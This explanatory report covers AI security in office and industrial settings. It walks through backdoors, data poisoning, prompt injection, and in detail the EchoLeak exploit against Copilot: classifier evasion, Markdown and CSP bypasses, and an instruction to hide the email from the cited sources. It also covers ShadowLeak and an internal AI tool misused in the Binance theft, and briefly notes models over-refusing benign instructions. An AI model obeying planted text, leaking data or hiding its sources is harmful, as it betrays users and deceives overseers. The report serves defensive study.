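# Security risks of deploying AI systems inside existing IT and industrial control environments

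## How AI systems fit into office networks, personal data rules and industrial plants

An AI system is a model together with the software, data stores, tools and accounts through which people use it. Organisations are now connecting these systems to office networks, stores of personal data and industrial machinery, much of which was designed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A chatbot with no connections to other systems can do little harm beyond giving its user a wrong answer. An agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through tools such as email or program code. It can delete a record or approve a payment, using whatever permissions it has been given.

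Security agencies mostly treat AI security as ordinary computer security with some new problems added. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, takes this approach. AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks, so they face the same threats as other computer systems. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, similarly describe the model as one component among sensors, databases and other programs in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. They argue that an attacker who already has access to those other components often finds it easier to tamper with them than to work out a mathematical attack on the model.

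### What offices and plants protect

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) applies the three traditional goals of computer security to neural networks: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see data. An attacker can breach it by, for example, recovering patient data from a medical prediction model. Integrity means that data are complete, correct and free of tampering. Availability means that people can use services and data when they need them. A spam filter that starts blocking genuine mail reduces availability.

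Offices run information technology (IT), the computers, networks and software that handle an organisation's information. Plants also run operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. In its 2023 guide to OT security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ranks the confidentiality and integrity of data highest for IT and treats momentary downtime as a minor risk. For OT, it ranks human safety first and protection of the physical process second, and notes that even a brief outage may be unacceptable.

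Offices usually give confidentiality the highest priority because they can restart a server in minutes but cannot take back a stolen customer file. If the file concerns identifiable people, data protection law adds legal duties to the commercial ones.

The plant's order of priorities follows from how its equipment works. For example, a sensor measures the water level in a tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and switches, compares the reading with a target and opens or closes a valve. This loop repeats, with each cycle lasting from milliseconds to minutes. An intruder learns little from seeing the water level but can overflow the tank by stopping the loop or falsifying the reading, so a failure of availability or integrity can become a physical hazard. For the same reason, some normal office precautions are dangerous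 in a plant, and NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. An office can lock an account after several wrong passwords, but locking an operator's console this way during an emergency could cause an accident.

Confidentiality still matters in an industrial plant. In their guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), written with seven partner agencies, the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) single out network diagrams, asset lists and control logic as remaining valuable to attackers for years.

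### The parts of a deployed AI system

Six parts matter for security: training data, model weights, serving software, retrieved documents, tools and accounts. Outsiders supply most of them.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by NIST, describes an industry in which a few general models support many applications, so the firm that uses a model is usually not the one that trained it. Developers of large models collect more text from public websites than their staff could read. One estimate the catalogue cites is 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, for a model with 520 billion weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Sometimes a dataset is only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy one of the listed domains and put new content there. A predictive model for a factory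 relies on fewer outside parties because it can learn from the factory's own sensors, but it then depends on whoever makes and calibrates them.

Serving software loads a model's weights and passes text or readings to and from the model. Volunteers and technology companies maintain much of this software as open-source code, and it often runs on a cloud provider's machines. Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package to the public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. Because the standard installer gave preference to the public index, people installing PyTorch got the attacker's package instead of the real component. The package copied usernames, network addresses and files from their computers.

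Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Some of those documents are the organisation's own. Others come from job applicants, equipment makers, customers who send email, or the owner of any web page the system can reach.

Tools let the model search, send information, make payments or run code, and they may come from vendors or independent developers. The model passes information to a tool and then processes the text the tool returns. According to ASD's ACSC, agents choose tools partly by their written descriptions and more often pick those with persuasive descriptions.

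The accounts an AI system uses determine what the whole system is allowed to access. The organisation has more control over these accounts than over the system's other parts, because its own administrators normally grant the permissions. The governing principle is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. A calendar assistant that can read every employee's meetings, when it needs only those of the person asking, breaks this principle, and nobody may notice for months.

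### Three kinds of weakness

Security failures in these systems fall roughly into three groups: loss of model integrity, faults in the data supply chain and attacks on a running system.

Model integrity means that a deployed model's weights and behaviour are those its owner approved. An organisation loses it when an attacker edits the weights or when the organisation downloads a model built to misbehave. The most troublesome alteration is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a road-sign reader that recognises ordinary stop signs and speed limits but reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. Tests on normal signs would not reveal the backdoor. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which they survived both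 a customer's own fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular job, and added safety training.

The data supply chain is the series of sources and handlers that data passes through before an AI system is trained on it or reads it. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Spammers have tried it by sending millions of emails meant to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from new mail. Many faults also arise without an attacker. Berghoff and colleagues report that as many as 30% of the labels in a dataset may be wrong. Models also drift, losing accuracy as the data they receive diverges from their training data, for example after a factory changes its process.

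This weakness overlaps with loss of model integrity. Poisoned data can plant a backdoor that makes a model behave in ways nobody approved, even though nobody altered its file. A checksum, a short code computed from a file to reveal later changes, will not detect this. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from March 2026, explains that such checks compare a copy with its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication.

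An attacker can manipulate a running AI system through its input, without changing its weights or training data. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gives a wrong output. In a well-known demonstration, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a school bus. It still looked like a school bus to a person, but the model classified it as an ostrich. Smith and Ingram caution that academic attacks of this kind often ignore operating conditions and may fail outside the laboratory. Prompt injection is text placed in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. It has fewer of these practical difficulties because the attacker needs only ordinary words. The attacker may type the text directly or, in the indirect form, leave it in a web page or document for the system to fetch.

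### Why a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

When a user asks an assistant a question, the serving software assembles a single sequence of text, usually starting with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the question and any retrieved documents. The model only predicts the next token from all the text before it, one token at a time. Nothing in this process marks which parts of the text are commands and which are reference material. Training makes the model more likely to follow the developer's instructions than a stranger's, but does not guarantee it.

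David C's essay *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiting system that uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them. If the model complies, it has treated the applicant's data as an instruction.

Programmers faced a similar problem in the 1990s with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database engine cannot execute the text. David C argues that current language models have no equivalent, because they do not keep instructions and data separate. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by labelling untrusted passages, training models to favour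 the developer's instructions, or filtering suspicious phrases. Filters are the least reliable of these measures, because an attacker can reword a sentence indefinitely.

The essay borrows the older idea of a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and would put the safeguards outside the model, in conventional software that limits what the model can do. One simple version came out of an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's, so an assistant reading a stranger's email can do only what the organisation would let the stranger do. The rule is attractive, but it restricts how assistants can act on strangers'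 email, which is much of what people want them for.

David C writes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, but acknowledges that this is a forecast. ASD's ACSC is more willing to recommend filters and a clear ranking of instructions, but it too describes input controls as a partial remedy.

### The Purdue model and the link into the plant

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe an industrial site as layers, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the model to show where AI is already used or might be.

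| Level | What sits there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves and motors | Sensor readings become training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | A small pre-trained model on the controller detects unusual readings |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and control software for one process or line | A model finds early signs of a faulty machine and alerts the operator |
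| 3: site-wide supervision | Production systems and the historian, a database of past readings | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems and company-wide planning | Language models and agents help with workflows, or compare plant and office data for signs of intrusion |

AI systems at levels 0 to 3 are mostly predictive models that work on numbers. Language models are typical of levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. As long as the lower and upper levels are not connected, false sensor readings are therefore the more natural concern at the lower levels and prompt injection at the upper ones.

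Equipment at the lower levels stays in service for a long time. NIST gives OT components a typical lifetime of 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT. Patching is slow because both the vendor and the plant have to test an update thoroughly. The plant then has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, since many processes cannot simply stop and start. Some OT runs on operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches. Support may come from a single vendor, who can withdraw it if the plant installs third-party security software without permission. Some old devices have too little memory or processing power for protections that are standard on office computers, such as encryption.

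Isolation used to make up for much of this. Early control systems ran on specialised hardware with their own protocols and had no connection to the outside. Companies began connecting them to outside networks for remote maintenance and business reporting well before language models, and AI is only the latest reason to do so.

A plant that wants to predict pump failures with a cloud model needs to send it vibration and temperature readings from the historian at level 3. The quickest way to set this up is to give the cloud service a standing login to the plant network. Anyone who takes over the service or steals its password can then enter the network and, if the plant's internal barriers are weak, reach the controllers that cannot be patched. Some OT devices create the same problem because their built-in AI features need an internet connection. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer that the plant push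 data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to the plant network.

### A maintenance assistant that reads manuals

In this invented example, small faults add up. A chemical plant's maintenance staff use a language-model assistant that retrieves passages from supplier manuals and can open work orders. Every night, the plant copies new manuals from a supplier's web portal without checking who changed them. The assistant's software puts manual text and instructions into one prompt, as such software generally does. The assistant's account can issue approved work orders for any machine on the site, because setting permissions for each machine was tedious.

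An attacker steals a supplier employee's password and adds a passage to a pump's manual. Weeks later, a technician asks the assistant about that pump's bearings. The software retrieves the altered page, the model treats the passage as an instruction, and the assistant issues an approved order to raise the pressure at which the pump shuts itself off. Another technician sees nothing unusual in the order and carries it out. The pump now runs without its proper safety limit. The attacker never entered the plant's network, the model's weights are the ones the plant approved, and the log records routine work by a known account.

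ASD's ACSC describes a similar hypothetical case in an office. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all that access, alters contracts and approves payments, and the audit trail again looks legitimate. Neither case shows how often such incidents happen.

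Four questions help explain a failure like this: what hostile or faulty material came in, what treated it as trustworthy, what access it then reached, and which control would have stopped it. At the plant, the material was a page in a manual. The nightly copy, then the model, and finally a technician treated it as trustworthy, and it reached the authority to approve work on any machine. A check on changed manuals might have kept the page out. An account that could only draft orders would have left the decision to an engineer, and that control also works when the supplier has made an honest misprint.

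## EchoLeak, an email that could make an office assistant leak company data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send an organisation's data to a stranger. Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, and more than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed it in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The two companies made the flaw public on 11 June.

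Microsoft rated the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, 9.3 out of 10 for severity, which counts as critical. The US government's vulnerability database gives it 7.5, or high, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both entries list the attack as requiring no account and no action by the victim. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from the Spanish cyber security institute INCIBE, classifies the flaw as command injection, a category older than language models.

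These scores rate how bad an attack could be and don't measure how often it happened. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft's advisory stated that nobody had exploited the flaw outside research. Microsoft runs the service, so outsiders largely have to trust its statement. The researchers did not know of any affected customers either.

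The fullest account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* by Itay Ravia (2025), who heads the Aim research group. It presents EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" data-leaking flaw in a major AI application, meaning that the victim does not have to open or click anything. The rest of the method was less new. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw discovered in the same assistant, Copilot, in February 2024. A phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the attack worked only if the employee clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before the Aim researchers found a way to attack without a click.

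### How the email reached the model

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for passages to use in its answers. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to the mailbox it searches.

The attacker still has to get the software to retrieve that text. Retrieval systems commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email about one subject would come up only when someone asked about that subject.

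Ravia's team got around this with one long email. Each section was headed as a guide to a different office matter, such as training new staff or taking leave, and repeated the same instructions. If the software splits long documents into passages, as many retrieval systems do, it can retrieve each section separately. An employee who asks about parental leave can then bring the attacker's text into the conversation without having opened the email. The team did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked internally, but found that this layout made it fetch the email for questions on various topics. Ravia does not give a success rate.

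At this point, Microsoft had put a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, to catch passages that try to give orders to an AI and keep them from the model. The researchers evaded it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Office emails often ask someone to gather information, and the wording of such a request does not show whether a person or a model will act on it. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real attacks for training a classifier.

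### How the data could leave without a click

Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. The researchers found one in how Copilot displayed its answers. A web address can carry extra text at its end, which the server at that address can record. In the email, the attacker instructed the model to add the most sensitive information it had to an address on the attacker's server. If the model put this address into its answer as a link, one click would send the data to that server.

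Copilot's software was supposed to remove links to outside sites before the employee saw the answer. The answers use Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The software removed links written in the usual form but missed a variant that gives the address on a separate line. It missed the same variant for images. A browser loads an image as soon as it displays the answer, so the researchers had the model write an image instead of a link, and the employee no longer had to click anything. The employee would have seen at most a broken picture.

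The browser had its own safeguard, a Content Security Policy, which lists the sites from which a page may load content. Copilot's list for images had more than two dozen entries, mostly Microsoft services, and the browser would block a direct request to the attacker's server. The researchers therefore looked for a permitted service that would contact the server on the browser's behalf, which the policy could not prevent. A SharePoint feature did so, but only after the employee had accepted an invitation to a site the attacker controlled. A Teams service that fetches content from other addresses required no such step. When the browser requested the image through Teams, Teams requested it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the company's data.

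Copilot normally lists the documents behind an answer, and seeing the email there might have made an employee suspicious. The email included a request not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it off the list.

### Why access control did not help

Copilot shows employees only data they are allowed to see, but this can include sensitive material, as heise online points out in *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The sender of the email never logged in, even with a stolen account. The employee was allowed to read both the email and the company's contracts, and Copilot was allowed to read them on the employee's behalf, so each access check gave the right result. The checks covered who could read a document, but not whether an outsider's text should decide what happened to its contents.

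Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a problem in ordinary computing that is essentially the confused deputy described earlier. He also considers it a breach of least privilege, though it was not one in the usual sense, because an administrator reviewing the employee's permissions might have found nothing to correct. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

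Narrower permissions could still have limited the loss. The attack could expose only what was in the model's context, which is the text the model had available while it answered. That included the conversation so far, the passages the software had fetched and a few details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. An attack on an employee who can open two contracts could therefore expose less than an attack on one who can open forty. Sensitive text can also reach the model's context by mistake, and Copilot has summarised confidential emails without an attacker's involvement.

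Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Invisible text in an email instructed the tool to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, the request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might not have detected the leak. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. As with EchoLeak, there were no known victims.

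Copilot had another serious flaw later that year. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists it with a severity score of 9.3, a description almost identical to EchoLeak's, and no known exploitation. The entry does not explain how the attack worked, so it may have had little in common with EchoLeak beyond the result.

### What gets past a 99% filter

Suppose that attackers send 1,000 hostile messages to each of three companies, and each company's filter stops 99% of them, so ten get through. At the first company, the assistant reads outside email alongside company files, and its answers can load outside images, so any of the ten messages might take data out. At the second, the assistant never uses outside email for questions about internal matters, so the model does not read the ten messages. At the third, the assistant does use outside email but displays its answers as plain text. The model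 may still follow the attacker's instructions and give a wrong answer, but it cannot leak data through an image.

Simon Willison's blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, which takes its title from Ravia's, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Willison had already seen attacks of this type in a dozen products. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon removed the third by stopping its assistant, Amazon Q for Business, from displaying links after researchers found that links could leak data. The change made the assistant less convenient to use. Willison's rule only addresses data theft, though, and an agent that can approve payments could do harm without sending any data out.

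The 99% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers can try again. If each message had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 100 different messages would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). In practice the chances are not independent, because a classifier usually classifies the same text the same way. An attacker who finds one wording that works can send it to 1,000 people, and the filter may stop none of the copies. A success rate measured on old attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how well the filter will work after someone finds such a wording.

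Filters also make the assistant less useful by blocking genuine messages. If the same company receives 100,000 genuine messages and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, the assistant misses 1,000 genuine messages to avoid 990 hostile ones. The company can loosen the filter to recover some genuine mail, but more attacks will get in.

Microsoft made Copilot's filtering stricter after EchoLeak. Copilot now strips embedded images and the link format used in the attack from incoming outside content, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025) based on public accounts. They would also remove every web address from an untrusted site before the model sees the text. The assistant could then no longer pass on a legitimate link from a customer. They acknowledge that attackers can encode their instructions or phrase them subtly enough to escape detection, and they did not measure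 how often any of these filters would work.

### Training models to resist

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore planted instructions. They show it many documents that contain such instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI has automated part of this work with a method called GPT-Red, which generates attacks for training and testing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety document for two models that the company added to ChatGPT in October, covers prompt injection among other risks. On indirect prompt injection, the kind used in EchoLeak, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% and GPT-6 Luna, the free version, scored 95.80%, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Both scored higher, at 99.99% and 99.79%, on tests of whether a model puts higher-ranking instructions first.

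If the scores for indirect injection are shares of attacks resisted, about 29 of every 1,000 attacks succeeded against Sol and 42 against Luna. That is a strong result for a single layer of defence. But OpenAI used GPT-Red for both the training and the tests, so an attacker using methods that differ from GPT-Red's might succeed more often.

An outside comparison gives a wider spread. PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, took professional tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and planted attacks in them, modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attackers' aims included stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems. These are some of the results from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*:

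| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, and its figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because the models and attacks were different. Still, the choice of model clearly matters a great deal, and at least some attacks worked on every model PromptArmor tested.

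Newer models are not always safer. Grok improved greatly between versions 4.5 and 4.7, but attacks succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro half the time, up from 31.4% against the earlier Kimi K3. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. The reviewers complained that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. A company that upgrades the model behind its assistant therefore needs to test the assistant again.

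In the example of the 1,000 messages, ten got past the filter. If the model then fell for one attack in ten, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in PromptArmor's test, one message would succeed. That estimate is probably too low, because the filter will have removed the crudest attacks, and the ten that remain are likely to be harder for the model to resist as well.

Training can make a model too suspicious. 鲍 reports that OpenAI saw its more capable models sometimes mistake ordinary obstacles in a test for prompt injection. An office assistant that made this mistake could be a nuisance, because a lot of legitimate work arrives as instructions inside documents. For example, a manager may forward a client's list of corrections and ask the assistant to make them, which requires following the client's text.

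### Keeping outside text away from decisions

The remaining approach is to accept that the model will sometimes follow hostile text and to limit what can happen when it does. Reddy and Gujral propose that an assistant answer from internal sources by default and use outside content only when the employee asks for it. They argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. They also mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some settings.

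This protection can make the assistant's answers out of date. An employee who asks when parts will arrive would get the date in the project plan, even if the supplier had written the day before to report a delay.

A more elaborate design lets the assistant use the supplier's email without following instructions in it. Ordinary software works out the steps from the employee's question alone: find the supplier's latest email, extract the delivery date and show it next to the date in the plan. A model with no tools and no access to other files reads the email, and the software accepts only a date from the model. Hostile text in the email could make the date wrong, but it could not add a step, open a contract or put a web address into the answer.

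This works well when someone can specify the steps in advance, but much less well for a request such as "sort out whatever this customer needs", where the email has to influence what the assistant does. Reddy and Gujral suggest that the assistant ask for permission before it takes an outside action, such as contacting an unfamiliar web address. With EchoLeak, this would at least have given the employee a visible sign of the attack. It would also interrupt people's work, and employees who see many permission requests may start approving them without reading.

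Reddy and Gujral also suggest putting tags around outside text and telling the model not to obey anything between them. The model processes the tags as ordinary text, so the result depends on how reliably its training makes it follow that instruction. They do not expect tagging alone to stop a zero-click leak. They have more confidence in a strict list of permitted image sources, or in a relay that loads only images whose addresses carry a valid signature. They base these judgments on reasoning about the attack and ran no experiments, so they have no success rates to compare with the scores for trained models.

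The main argument for such designs is that an email cannot make a program do something it has no means of doing, such as loading an outside image. But this protection works only if the program has no gaps. Microsoft's list of permitted image sources was a control of this kind, and EchoLeak bypassed it through a single Teams service that relayed requests.

Closing that relay would have stopped the version of the attack that used it. Keeping outside email out of answers about company matters would have stopped the attack earlier, even if the display still had gaps. Copilot's customers could not make either change in early 2025 because Microsoft controlled both the retrieval and the display.

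## The Binance theft and the internal AI tool that widened it

EchoLeak had no known victims, but the theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, cost about $6.3 billion. The thieves hacked an employee's computer, reached one of the exchange's internal AI tools through it, and then used the tool to reach the computers of two engineers. Nine days later, on 29 October 2026, they emptied wallets at the exchange. Nobody has reported a flaw in the model behind the tool, or prompt injection of the kind EchoLeak used.

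Binance published its main account of the theft in a post on X on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes much of it. The account is preliminary and comes from the company whose security failed. Binance has asked three outside firms, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, to examine its systems, but had released none of their findings by 26 November, according to *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

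The FBI blames a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, rejected the accusation, as The Korea Herald reported in *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026).

### From a search advert to the wallets

In June, an engineer who ran the software behind Binance's wallets clicked a malicious advert in a search engine and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other programs on Apple computers. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who else worked on the wallets.

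In September, someone posing as a project director contacted another software engineer through a genuine recruitment platform. A supposed HR representative interviewed the engineer and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. The engineer then had an interview with the "chief executive". Near the end, the interviewer told the engineer to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. Malicious code in the assignment ran during setup, replaced part of a legitimate development tool and let the attackers send commands to the machine. Binance's security software did not detect the code.

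Security experts had warned for years about hackers using fake job interviews, and Binance had already blocked 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

On 20 October, the attackers used the job-seeker's computer and the internal AI tool to take over two more machines. One belonged to the wallet operations engineer who had installed the tampered Homebrew in June, the other to a wallet software engineer. On the operations engineer's computer they found a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a server separately from the programs around them. A token is a string of characters that a system accepts as proof of permission.

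On the evening of 29 October, the attackers logged on to the wallet software engineer's computer. They used the operations engineer's credentials to deploy a container and start a malicious script targeting the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

Every cryptocurrency wallet has a private key, a secret number, and a transfer is valid only if it is signed with that key. An exchange cannot have a person sign each withdrawal, so it runs a service that signs them automatically for its "hot" wallets, which it keeps online to pay customers quickly. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that any key had leaked. The thieves did not need a key because they had a program inside the network that could submit withdrawals.

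That first statement, from 30 October, attributed the theft to a single engineer's laptop and did not mention an AI tool. Four days later, the account included three computers and the tool, and it may well change again.

### What the thieves took and what Binance recovered

The first transfers left at 20:05 UTC. In four minutes, five hot wallets sent 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to an address the attackers controlled. Other wallets sent about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP, and bitcoin transfers followed.

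An internal alert about large transfers prompted Binance to suspend withdrawals, but money kept leaving until 23:56 UTC, nearly four hours after the first transfer. The suspension evidently did not cancel authorisations the attackers had already obtained. AsiaOne reports that they had used 50 signing transactions to manipulate the account, and that Binance had to devise new procedures to revoke the resulting authorisations.

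Binance valued the affected assets at $6.34 billion but warned that the figure could change with prices and further accounting, as EconoTimes reported in *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026). TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, separately counted $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). Outsiders can check the size of the loss on these public blockchains, but they have only Binance's account of what happened on the engineers' computers.

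Tether and Circle froze some of the stolen money. Both companies issue stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, and can freeze them at a given address. Tether froze more than $1.5 billion and Circle more than $800 million, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted*. Binance put the total frozen at about $3 billion on 30 October, and the total frozen or intercepted at $2.85 billion on 3 November. By the later figure, about $3.5 billion had been neither frozen nor intercepted.

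Binance promised to use an emergency fund and its own money to cover the losses. It had replaced 98% of the missing assets by 31 October and all of them by 13 November, and it reported that no customer had lost money. In late November it announced that it had restored withdrawals.

### What Binance disclosed about the AI tool

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. According to Binance, the attackers reached the company's own AI tool through the job-seeker's computer on 20 October, and the tool helped them take over two more computers. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

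Published reports do not identify the tool, its model or the user account it ran under, or explain how it helped the attackers. It may have been able to run commands on colleagues' computers, or to change shared code that the two engineers later ran. It may have stored passwords that employees had pasted into it. The attackers may have used it only to find out who had access to what, and then broken in by other means. All of these possibilities are consistent with what Binance has disclosed, but they require different fixes. For example, restricting what the tool can change would not protect passwords stored in its chat history.

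Some coverage overstates the AI tool's role in the theft. Constantin opens by writing that the attackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. According to the timeline later in the article, they used it to reach two developers' systems, then got into the signing service nine days later with stolen credentials. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) is more careful, noting that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own.

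The company rebuilt the tool's access controls. This is only weak evidence that the tool's permissions were too broad, because a company would probably rebuild any system that intruders had used.

### Whose authority a tool acts under

Delegated access is permission that a person or organisation gives a program to act on their behalf. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) explains that an agent using a tool acts under its own identity and within the limits of its credentials. The system that receives the agent's call checks those credentials, but it cannot identify who typed the original request unless the agent's software passes that information on.

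A hypothetical company has 40 engineers and an AI assistant that repairs software on their computers. Each engineer logs in every morning with a password and a code from a phone. The browser then keeps a session token so the engineer does not have to log in again for every question.

Later the engineer asks the assistant to fix a broken program. The assistant sends a command to the system that manages the company's computers, and the system checks whether the assistant's account has permission. Any of the 40 engineers may need help, so the administrators have given that account control of all 40 machines. The engineer can change only one computer directly, but can ask the assistant to change any of them.

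Now suppose the engineer runs a malicious coding test. The attacker's code waits for the morning login and then uses the open session, so the attacker needs neither the password nor the phone. The attacker asks the assistant to install a program on a colleague's computer, and the management system accepts the command because the assistant's account is allowed to give it. The attacker can now reach 40 machines through one stolen login. Unless the software also records who made the request, the log will show only that the assistant did maintenance.

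This is another confused deputy problem, but nobody had to trick the model. The request came through the channel the company set up for genuine users, so training a model to ignore instructions hidden in documents would not help. A cautious model might question an odd request, but an attacker could word it as routine work.

Kurtz and Krawiecka also warn that a series of individually authorised steps can add up to something nobody approved. They say large organisations have more than 80 machine identities, such as service accounts and access tokens, for every human one. Administrators are unlikely to review that many by hand.

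### Limiting what a stolen login can reach

One remedy is to give the assistant its own identity and attach the requesting engineer's identity to every command. The management system then allows only actions that both the assistant and the engineer have permission to take. In the invented company, the stolen login would give access only to the one computer the attacker already had. Administrators could also switch the assistant off without locking anyone out. Makhana Mornings reports that on 15 October, two weeks before the theft, India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, recommended giving AI agents separate identities and limited privileges, controlling which network addresses they can contact, and logging their important actions. The drawback is that the assistant could no longer update a program for the whole team at one engineer's request, which may be what the company wanted it for.

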